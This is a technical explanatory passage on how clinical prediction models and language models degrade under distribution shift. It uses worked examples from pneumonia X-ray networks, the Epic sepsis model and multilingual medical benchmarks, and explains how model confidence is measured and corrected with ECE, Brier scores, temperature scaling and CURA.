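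Whether 28 false alarms are too many depends on their consequences. If an alarm only makes the doctor look again at a patch of tissue, that seems a small burden for finding an early cancer. However, Jaspers and colleagues warn that frequent false alarms lengthen the procedure and erode doctors' trust, and a sensitive alarm doesn't help a doctor who has learned to ignore it.

### Correcting a prediction for a new prevalence

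A hospital can correct a predicted probability for prevalence shift without retraining the model. The calculation uses odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease at the old one)

Suppose the model from the hospital with 20% prevalence gives a patient at the second hospital a 50% chance of disease, which is odds of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. The overall odds of disease are 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204 at the second hospital and 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 at the original one, so the patient's corrected odds are 1 × 0.0204 / 0.25 = 0.082. That is a probability of 0.082 / 1.082, or about 7.5%. By the same calculation, a prediction of 90% becomes about 42%.

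This is Bayes' rule, and it is exact if the model's probabilities were calibrated at the first hospital, the new prevalence is known, and P(x given y) is the same in both places. The last condition often fails. Butler and colleagues note that patients in hospital are usually sicker than patients in general practice, or have already been referred by a family doctor. So when a hospital model is used in general practice, the disease is rarer and at an earlier stage. Correcting only for rarity would leave errors, because early disease produces different test results.

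Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of correction in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They trained networks on 30 medical image tasks and simulated new hospitals by changing the proportions of healthy and diseased cases. Adjusting the models to the new proportions reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. This is close to a best case, because resampling the same images keeps P(x given y) fixed. The adjustment needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, yet only one of 53 papers that used the same datasets explicitly mentioned recalibration.

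The correction also doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients, so it can't make the model better at separating the sick from the healthy. A hospital can still use it to decide where to set the threshold.

### When a model learns to recognise the hospital

In shortcut learning, a model relies on a cue that accompanies the disease in its training data without being part of the disease. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a startup developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Healthy older men were hard to recruit, so the startup used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. An algorithm could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly by detecting differences in age.

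The best-known medical example is a set of neural networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained one network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH, then tested it on images that were not in its training data.

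| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The network did no better on either of its two home hospitals alone than it did in Indiana. The figure of 0.931 was inflated, because a network can score well on the mixed images by identifying the hospital each one came from. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking for pneumonia, gives an AUROC of 0.861. A separate network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two sites. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital.

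To test whether differences in prevalence encourage this shortcut, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between Mount Sinai and the NIH. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUROC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana, so a developer who tested only at the training hospitals would have chosen the model that did worse in Indiana.

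Training at a single hospital doesn't avoid the problem. A network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its wards apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two areas used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they inspected the images by hand.

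Some shortcuts even work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It could then pass tests all over the world and still miss the collapse in patients who don't have a tube yet, for whom it would be most useful.

The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 of the images showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885. The hospitals also labelled their images differently. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so some of the gap in prevalence came from different definitions of a positive image.

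Image models still lose accuracy on new data. One team in the Barrett's competition recorded an AUROC of 0.946 on held-back parts of the training data and 0.771 on a separate development set. Prevalence can't explain that fall, because AUROC doesn't depend on it. The training images came from two Dutch centres and the organisers' own test images from 12, and the anonymisation process had left marks on some of the training images. The difference in centres or these marks could have contributed to the fall. Performance can also fall within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, found that a network's AUROC for spotting COVID-19 on chest X-rays fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution, whose X-rays were collected over a longer period.

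Dockès and colleagues recommend holding out entire hospitals when testing a model, and reporting the worst hospital's result as well as the average. A random split of patients puts every hospital in both the training and test data, so a model that relies on hospital-specific shortcuts can still score well.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a company that sells medical records software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff when the score is high. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system, 7% of which involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising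 alerts in 18% of all stays. About one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis.

Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. According to one of the researchers in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes alone. The Michigan team mainly used clinical criteria, which it considered more meaningful for patients. A hospital that wants to catch sepsis early should care more about the Michigan definition, because billing codes don't help patients who are deteriorating.

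Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) combined three studies with 922,754 cases and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Heterogeneity was 99.7%, meaning that almost none of the variation between sites was due to chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform at a particular hospital.

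Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tracked it across 227,091 visits between 2023 and 2025 at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it first. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

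| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but the differences between sites are still large, and prevalence doesn't explain them. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet a higher share of MetroHealth's alerts were correct. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that develop in hospital, where patients are more complicated. They found no sign that the model worked unusually well or badly for any group by age, sex, race or ethnicity, after adjusting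 for how common sepsis was in each group.

A hospital can't safely use another hospital's settings. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, so it would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

The 60% figure for Michigan leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without an available blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable in those circumstances. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

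### Other languages, typing errors and unfamiliar drugs

A language model's input x is text, so a new language or a misspelt drug name also shifts the data. In *CLINIC*, Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025) built a test of 28,800 items in 15 languages from professionally translated health information on MedlinePlus, a US government site. They gave it to 13 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and three models specialised for medicine. All 13 are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

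The researchers grouped languages by how much training text is available. Averaged across all tasks, the models did best in languages such as English, Spanish and Hindi, and much worse in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. One task instructed the models to abstain if they were unsure. On this task, Phi-4-mini, a small model, scored about 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali but 24.5% in the four languages with the least text. A clinic that tested this safeguard in Russian would therefore learn little about how well it works for Somali-speaking patients.

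In another task, Ghosh and colleagues added a risk factor to a case and then cancelled it, so the answer should have stayed the same. They scored how similar the two answers were, with 1 meaning identical. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.78 in the best-resourced languages and 0.74 in the worst-resourced, while OpenBioLLM-8B fell from 0.72 to 0.61 despite its medical training.

They also altered the questions by misspelling medical terms, mixing two languages, using confusing abbreviations and adding irrelevant medical text. Small models changed their answers most. The score again measures similarity rather than correctness, so it is hard to judge how much this matters for patients. Two answers that differ only in a drug's dose would score as nearly the same, and a model that gives the same wrong answer twice would score perfectly.

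To test how models handle unfamiliar content, the researchers inserted the names of drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training data ended, and told the models to refuse if they didn't know the drug. The commercial models refused about 90% of the time or more. Medical and small open models refused less often, with a low of about 18% in one group of languages. These rates would be easier to interpret alongside the refusal rate for familiar drugs, since a model that refused every question would get 100%.

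Putting the triage vignettes into a patient's voice barely changed overall accuracy in the experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, so informal wording may matter less than expected. But those messages kept every fact, whereas a frightened person typing on a phone is likely to both misspell words and leave facts out.

What people ask also changes over time. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small language models on real English prompts from 2023 and 2024. They compared each model with one trained on prompts that better matched the test data in date, type of user or location. The mismatched models lost 73% of the comparisons on average, and 88% when the mismatch was in the type of user.

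The 73% is the share of contests lost, not a drop in accuracy, and a slightly worse answer counts as a loss just as a useless one does. The prompts weren't specifically medical, and the models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest general-purpose models. It is more relevant to a hospital that trains a small model on questions from its doctors and later opens it to patients.

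### Detecting drift in use

Drift is a shift that develops while a model is in use. The easiest way to look for it is to compare the incoming data with older data, which needs no knowledge of what happened to the patients. For a yes-or-no item, such as whether a patient takes a certain drug, a common measure is the standardised mean difference:

d = (p₂ − p₁) / √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of patients with the item in the earlier and later periods. If use of the drug rises from 10% to 15%, d is 0.05 / 0.33, or about 0.15. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), which examined a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, treated a difference of 0.1 in either direction as large. It also considered how strongly each item affected the prediction, which is sensible because a big change in something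 the model barely uses is harmless.

*Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) gives an example of a change that input monitoring should catch. A hospital updates its screening procedure, and a laboratory value on which the model relies heavily becomes less common in the records. Input monitoring can't detect a pure concept shift, because the distribution of inputs, P(x), stays the same. If doctors adopt a new definition of sepsis, for example, the distribution of blood results won't change. The model's own confidence is a poor substitute for monitoring because it can also become misleading when conditions change, as can the coverage guarantees of methods set up on earlier cases.

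A hospital needs patient outcomes to find out whether a model's predictions have become less accurate, and these can take a long time to arrive. Fully checking a model that predicts ten-year heart risk takes ten years. The hospital never learns some outcomes, because a patient whom the model wrongly clears may not have the test that would reveal the mistake. Rare diseases also provide few cases to check. At 1% prevalence, 1,000 patients include about ten cases. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 70%, the model would miss about three of them instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

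A model can also influence the outcomes used to judge it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would help make the alert count as correct. The effect was probably small, since sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years after the new version arrived. The definition also left out patients whose sepsis went untreated. For other outcomes, the bias can run the other way. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents a cardiac arrest, the alert looks like a false alarm because no arrest followed.

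The US has had little official reporting of drift. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) notes that the national database of medical device problems had no way to record a change in a model's input data, because such a change is not an adverse event.

### What retraining and local adjustment can repair

To correct for covariate shift, developers can give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones. Each patient's weight is the share of similar patients in the new setting divided by their share in the training data. If older people make up 10% of the training data and 40% of the new hospital's patients, each older person gets a weight of 4 and each younger person a weight of 0.67 (60% / 90%).

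Weighting can't create information that was never collected. If the training data contain only men, no weighting will make them represent women. If they contain only a few older people, the model will depend heavily on those few. In the UK Biobank experiment, weighting helped a simple linear model but made a more flexible one worse, because that model had already learned the pattern for both age groups. Removing the influence of age, which may sound fairer, made predictions worse in every case because age helped predict who smoked.

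Retraining a model after concept shift, a change in the relationship between inputs and labels, requires new labels. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the old data contain no information about how this relationship has changed. A hospital that adopts a new definition of sepsis therefore has to relabel old records or wait for new ones before it can retrain.

The results from Epic's second sepsis model are encouraging for local adjustment, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from local data. Epic changed the type of algorithm at the same time, and no hospital in the study ran the new version without adjusting it. The adjusted model still produced 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would considerably reduce the total but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

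Local retraining can also teach a model local shortcuts. A network retrained on Mount Sinai's X-rays could learn which scanner belongs to which department, use that in its predictions, and become less accurate when the hospital buys new scanners. And if the new labels depend on what doctors did after seeing the old model's alerts, the retrained model will partly learn to reproduce the old model's output.

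Sometimes the solution is to correct the model's input data rather than the model itself. Butler and colleagues describe a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the data look different and reweight the training patients, but this has little effect. The two hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient would produce different readings in each. The solution is to calibrate the measurements.

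## How a model's confidence is measured and corrected

When a model is used on unfamiliar patients or data, its confidence should fall along with its accuracy, so that staff know to check more of its answers. To test whether it does, evaluators need a way to compare confidence with results. For a language model, they also need a way to obtain a confidence figure.

### Reliability diagrams, calibration error and Brier scores

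A reliability diagram sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means the model is overconfident in that group, as when answers with an average confidence of 90% are right only 70% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence:

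ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers, nₘ is the number in group m (usually called a bin), and accₘ and confₘ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. A perfect score is 0.

The Brier score looks at each answer separately:

Brier score = (1 / n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

In this formula, pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while one given with 60% confidence adds 0.36.

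Suppose Models C and D each answer 100 cases and get 80 right. Model C's stated confidence is 80% in every case, while Model D's varies.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 80% on all 100 cases | 95% on 60 cases, 57.5% on 40 |
| Right answers | 80 of 100 | 57 of 60, and 23 of 40 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.126 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.78 |

Both models have zero calibration error. Model D, for example, is right on 57 of the 60 answers it gives with 95% confidence and 23 of the 40 it gives with 57.5% confidence. A clinician who checks those 40 less confident answers will find 17 of Model D's 20 errors. Checking 40 of Model C's answers would reveal only about eight errors, because its confidence is the same for every answer and the clinician would have to choose at random. The AUROC measures this difference if it compares the model's confidence in right and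 wrong answers, instead of its scores for ill and healthy patients, and counts ties as half.

The Brier score is also better for Model D, but it depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Model C's 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2, the score of any model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80%. On a harder test, a model that is right half the time and always states 50% would score 0.25, despite being perfectly calibrated. Brier scores from different tests are therefore hard to compare. Even on the same test, two models can have the same score but differ in accuracy and calibration. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of calibration in language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied at 0.103. Gemini was right more often (83% against 76%), while Claude had the lower ECE (0.069 against 0.086).

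In practice, too, a model's calibration can improve without its discrimination improving. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, gave four open models 1,552 questions from Spain's exam for junior doctors. All four were overconfident, with average confidence of 91–99% and accuracy of 62–76%. Two of them, Gemma-3-27B and MedGemma-27B, differ only in that MedGemma has extra medical training. MedGemma's ECE was lower by 0.026, but its AUROC was practically the same and its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower. The extra training had made the model less confident in right and wrong answers alike, without helping it tell them apart. A hospital that chose between the two by ECE alone would have picked the less accurate model, and its confidence scores would have been no more useful for finding mistakes.

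### Where a language model's confidence comes from

Because a language model returns text, somebody has to decide what counts as its confidence.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. This works with any model, and users can understand the result. But the percentage is just more generated text, and it often varies too little to be useful. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) asked nine models from 2024 for a confidence from 0 to 100. The models mostly gave multiples of five above 80, whether or not their answers were right.

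Another option is token probability. A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence. This takes only one run, but the developer has to make the probabilities available. Bentegeac and colleagues could not include Claude or Gemini because their developers did not.

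Token probability measures confidence less well for long answers, because a model can word the same diagnosis in many ways and divides its probability among them. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) had ten open models write out answers to 1,810 clinical questions. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the average token probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.66.

Measuring agreement between repeated answers avoids the problem of access. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its output, and the share of runs that give the most common answer is used as its confidence. Each run takes time and costs money, and the method fails when a model keeps making the same mistake. In an extreme case reported by *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B had an average agreement of 100% on questions about medical images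 but was right only 80% of the time. The AUROC was 0.500, so agreement was no better than Model C's constant 80% at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Agreement also ignores how the remaining answers are spread. If five runs give A, A, A, B, B or A, A, A, B, C, agreement is 60% both times, although the model seems less settled when it gives three different answers. Entropy captures this:

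H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of runs that give answer i. The entropy is 0.97 for A, A, A, B, B and 1.37 for A, A, A, B, C, and higher values mean more uncertainty.

For free text, entropy should be calculated over meanings, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same answer. This is called semantic entropy. It requires a reliable way to decide which answers mean the same thing. Treating two different doses of a drug as equivalent, for example, would hide uncertainty. Testoni and Calixto largely avoided this difficulty by grouping answers by which of four listed options the model chose. With ten answers per question, semantic entropy raised DeepSeek-R1-70B's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

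A linear probe uses a language model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers that represent text as the model processes it, to estimate whether an answer is right. The probe is a simple formula that weights and adds these numbers. It needs only one run of the model, but someone has to train it on answers already marked right or wrong. It also needs access to the hidden states, which outside users of GPT or Claude don't have.

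*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) trained linear probes on four small open models. The probes predicted correctness better than agreement between repeated answers did, by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC. On the two largest models, however, they did about as well as a much simpler method: asking the model whether the answer is correct and reading the token probability of "Yes". The probes also tended to reject correct statements that contained a negation.

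Testoni and Calixto tested a confidence measure for reasoning models that needs only one run. They counted the tokens, self-directed questions and uses of the word "Wait" in a model's written reasoning, then fitted a formula that used these counts to predict whether the answer was correct. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the AUROC was 0.79, not far below that of semantic entropy. For s1.1-32B, it was 0.77, the same as a measure based on token probability and well below the 0.86 from semantic entropy. The approach may be useful for some models, but counting "Wait" relies on a writing pattern that developers could easily remove through training.

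### What the medical comparisons found

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) asked six models 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and had them rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after each answer. The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the ECE each model would have had if it had always stated 100%.

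| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if always 100% certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |

Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, and its ECE was only slightly lower than if it had given 100% confidence for every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest ECE, but GPT-5's was so close that their order could easily be due to chance. Some of the measured error is also noise. A perfectly calibrated model that always gave 90% confidence would still have an average ECE of about 0.024 on sets of 100 questions, because its accuracy on each set would rarely be exactly 90%.

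An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 can come from a model that is too cautious, such as one that states 60% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Boie and colleagues therefore overstate what the measure shows when they say that an ECE of 0.10 means at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten.

Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability on 2,522 MedQA questions. Token probability was better at separating right answers from wrong ones for all nine models. Using it instead of stated confidence raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.87 for GPT-4o, from 0.58 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70b and from 0.51 to 0.71 for Phi-3-Mini. GPT-4o's answers were right 98% of the time when its token probability was above the best cut-off, and 66% of the time when it was below.

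That cut-off rounds to 100%, however, so the useful information was in tiny differences between probabilities that would all look like certainty to a doctor. Token probability was much better than stated confidence for ranking GPT-4o's answers, but only slightly better as an estimate of the chance that an answer was correct, with a Brier score of 0.09 compared with 0.10.

Stated confidence has improved in some newer models but not others. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.87 for Qwen3.7-Plus and 0.84 for GLM-5.1 on 200 MedQA questions, similar to GPT-4o's result with token probability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.54 and Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.46.

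Kim and colleagues' study of inflexible reasoning tested agreement and entropy on questions written to mislead. They ran each question 15 times, changing the patient's age by up to ten days so that the model would not see identical text. The leading models of late 2024 and early 2025 were overconfident by both measures, and smaller models were worse. Brier scores were much worse than on 254 ordinary clinical questions, but part of that difference reflects lower accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 was right on 52% of the misleading questions, so even a constant, perfectly calibrated confidence of 52% would have given a Brier score of about 0.25. The reliability diagrams are better evidence of overconfidence because they compare the models' confidence with their accuracy.

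DeepSeek-R1's consistency was a particularly poor guide to its accuracy on the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. It consistently got nine of them right, but it got another eight wrong in at least 11 of the 15 runs.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, compared several ways to measure a model's confidence on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine, which included ultrasound images and sometimes other scans. They ran four models 20 times per case and tested a combined score, which multiplies the share of runs that gave an answer by the average confidence the model stated for it. If answer A appears in 12 of 20 runs with an average stated confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 80%, or 48%. The model's confidence for the case is the score of its highest-scoring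 answer.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, first stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| AUROC, agreement | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| AUROC, combined score | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ECE, first stated confidence | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| ECE, combined score | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

Repeating the question helped most with Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated confidence was nearly useless for spotting errors. For Claude, asking once did slightly better than any method based on 20 runs. With only 94 cases, most of these differences could be due to chance. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Gemini's 0.83 runs from 0.73 to 0.92.

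The combined score's lower ECE is less impressive than it looks, because multiplying a stated confidence by a share of runs can only lower that confidence or leave it unchanged. This will usually help when a model is overconfident, but it would make an underconfident model's calibration worse. Han and colleagues also developed and tested the score on the same cases, and they say it needs validation on others.

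GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer a case once and about 29 minutes to answer it 20 times. Ten runs were enough for fairly stable results but took about 16 minutes, which is too long for many urgent decisions.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence without retraining it. It became a standard method after Chuan Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* in 2017. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each option i a raw score zᵢ. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number, T, before converting them:

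pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the scores for four possible diagnoses are 4, 1, 0 and 0. The leading diagnosis gets a probability of 92% with T = 1 and 67% with T = 2. The order of the diagnoses stays the same, so the model's answer does not change.

To choose the temperature T, a developer takes cases with known answers that the model was not trained on and finds the value that minimises the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer after adjustment by T. An overconfident model needs a T above 1. Only T has to be fitted, so the method doesn't need many cases. "Temperature" is also the name of a setting that controls how random a model's output is, but changing that setting does not by itself calibrate the model.

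Like the correction for prevalence, rescaling barely improves discrimination. If Model C had stated 99% confidence in every answer, rescaling could cut its ECE from 0.19 to zero but would leave its AUROC at 0.5.

Platt scaling is a closely related method that fits an S-shaped curve to turn any score into a probability. Mishra and colleagues used it on their probes and reduced the average ECE from 0.341 to 0.135. Even so, 15 of the 16 combinations of model and writing style still had an ECE above 0.05, a common threshold for good calibration. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, reduced the average only to 0.234. The researchers think it fitted chance patterns in the small set of cases used for the correction.

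Confidence is harder to correct when models answer in free text. Testoni and Calixto did not use temperature scaling because their models divided text into tokens differently, and some answered with a label while others wrote whole sentences. The probability of a long sentence doesn't mean the same thing as the probability of a single-letter answer, so it isn't obvious what to rescale.

### CURA

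Clinical Uncertainty Risk Alignment (CURA) corrects a model's confidence during training. Chenyang Lu, one of its developers, is quoted in Miller's *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know* as saying that doctors sometimes follow wrong predictions and sometimes reject correct ones, and that a more accurate estimate of uncertainty could help with both problems.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, worked with language models that read a patient's notes and predict an outcome, such as death within seven days of leaving hospital. They first train the model on past notes with known outcomes, then freeze it. Each patient's notes become a list of numbers, and similar patients should get similar lists. Several small classifiers turn these numbers into risks, and CURA averages them. It trains the classifiers to minimise the sum of three penalties:

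L = L_base + L_ind + L_coh

L_base is the ordinary penalty for poor predictions. L_ind works on individual patients and penalises a mismatch between uncertainty and error. It uses a, the probability the model gave to what actually happened, and u, an entropy-based uncertainty score from 0 to 1:

L_ind = average of −(1 − a) log u − a log(1 − u), multiplied by a chosen weight

If the model gives a patient a 5% risk of death, u is about 0.29. Before weighting, the penalty is about 0.38 if the patient survives and 1.21 if the patient dies, so a confident mistake receives roughly three times the penalty of a confident correct prediction.

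The penalty L_coh compares each patient with similar patients in the training data. If 30% of a patient's nearest neighbours died, it pulls the predicted risk of death towards 30%, even if the patient survived. The pull is strongest where the neighbours' outcomes are most mixed. This discourages certain predictions about a patient when similar patients had different outcomes.

Wang and colleagues tested CURA on a US hospital's records from the MIMIC-IV database. With the BioGPT model, CURA improved the Brier score on all five prediction tasks. For death within seven days, the Brier score fell from 0.032 to 0.015 and the AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.89. Two established methods, which average predictions from several models or from randomly altered versions of one model, had Brier scores of 0.029 and 0.034.

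These gains started from a weak baseline. Only 0.88% of patients died within seven days, so predicting a 0.88% risk for every patient would score about 0.009, better than CURA. For death within 30 days, CURA scored 0.038, and a constant forecast would again do better, at about 0.028. CURA is still far more useful than a constant forecast because it can rank patients, but CURA's probabilities were not well calibrated.

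A likely reason is that training gave extra weight to patients with the rarer outcome, which tends to inflate predicted risks. Platt scaling, or a correction for the true prevalence, might have fixed much of this inflation with little extra work. The main experiments don't compare CURA with either method, so they don't show that CURA is worth the extra training.

The researchers also report that CURA had the lowest rate of false reassurance on four of the five tasks. False reassurance means that a patient who went on to have the outcome had been given a low predicted risk with low uncertainty. However, u is calculated from the predicted risk, so low uncertainty (u below 0.1) just means a risk below about 1.3%, and a model could reduce false reassurance by overstating everyone's risk. The comparison of missed deaths is more convincing. When each method handled the same share of patients automatically,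 starting with those it was most certain about, CURA missed fewer deaths across most of the range.

### When wording, specialty or question source changes

A correction fitted on one set of cases can fail on another. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tested ConfTuner, a method that trains models to state calibrated confidence, on questions about medical images. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.068 on one question set but 0.229 and 0.360 on two harder ones. The model had learned a level of confidence that suited the easier questions and largely kept to it on the harder ones. Outside medicine, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that one version of its correction worked well on familiar questions but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities on different maths problems.

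New questions alone do not necessarily worsen calibration. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues tested four models on the Spanish exam of January 2026, which took place after all four had been released, so its questions could not have been in their training data. Compared with earlier exams, the models' average confidence was almost the same, their accuracy was slightly higher and their calibration was no worse. But the new questions came from the same exam series and had the same style and language.

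Mishra and colleagues tried to separate the effects of wording, specialty and question source on probes. They took 500 MedQA questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them in four styles: a textbook, a patient's message, a doctor's shorthand and casual internet language. They trained the probes on the textbook versions, and the average AUROC on new questions in that style was 0.775.

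| What changed | Average fall in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Wording | 0.10 |
| Question source: MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Question source: MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Doctors' shorthand was the hardest style for all four models, which is a problem for a tool that might read clinical notes. Training on a mixture of styles recovered about 0.06 of the AUROC lost to changes in wording. On 84 real questions from the public, the probes worked moderately well with the two larger models (AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.68) but poorly with the two smaller ones.

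On MedMCQA, the probes' performance fell close to guessing. Rewriting 100 of the questions to look like MedQA made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), so format was not the cause. By elimination, Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's wrong options were written. If so, the probes had partly learned what wrong answers look like in MedQA, a shortcut like recognising the hospital from an X-ray.

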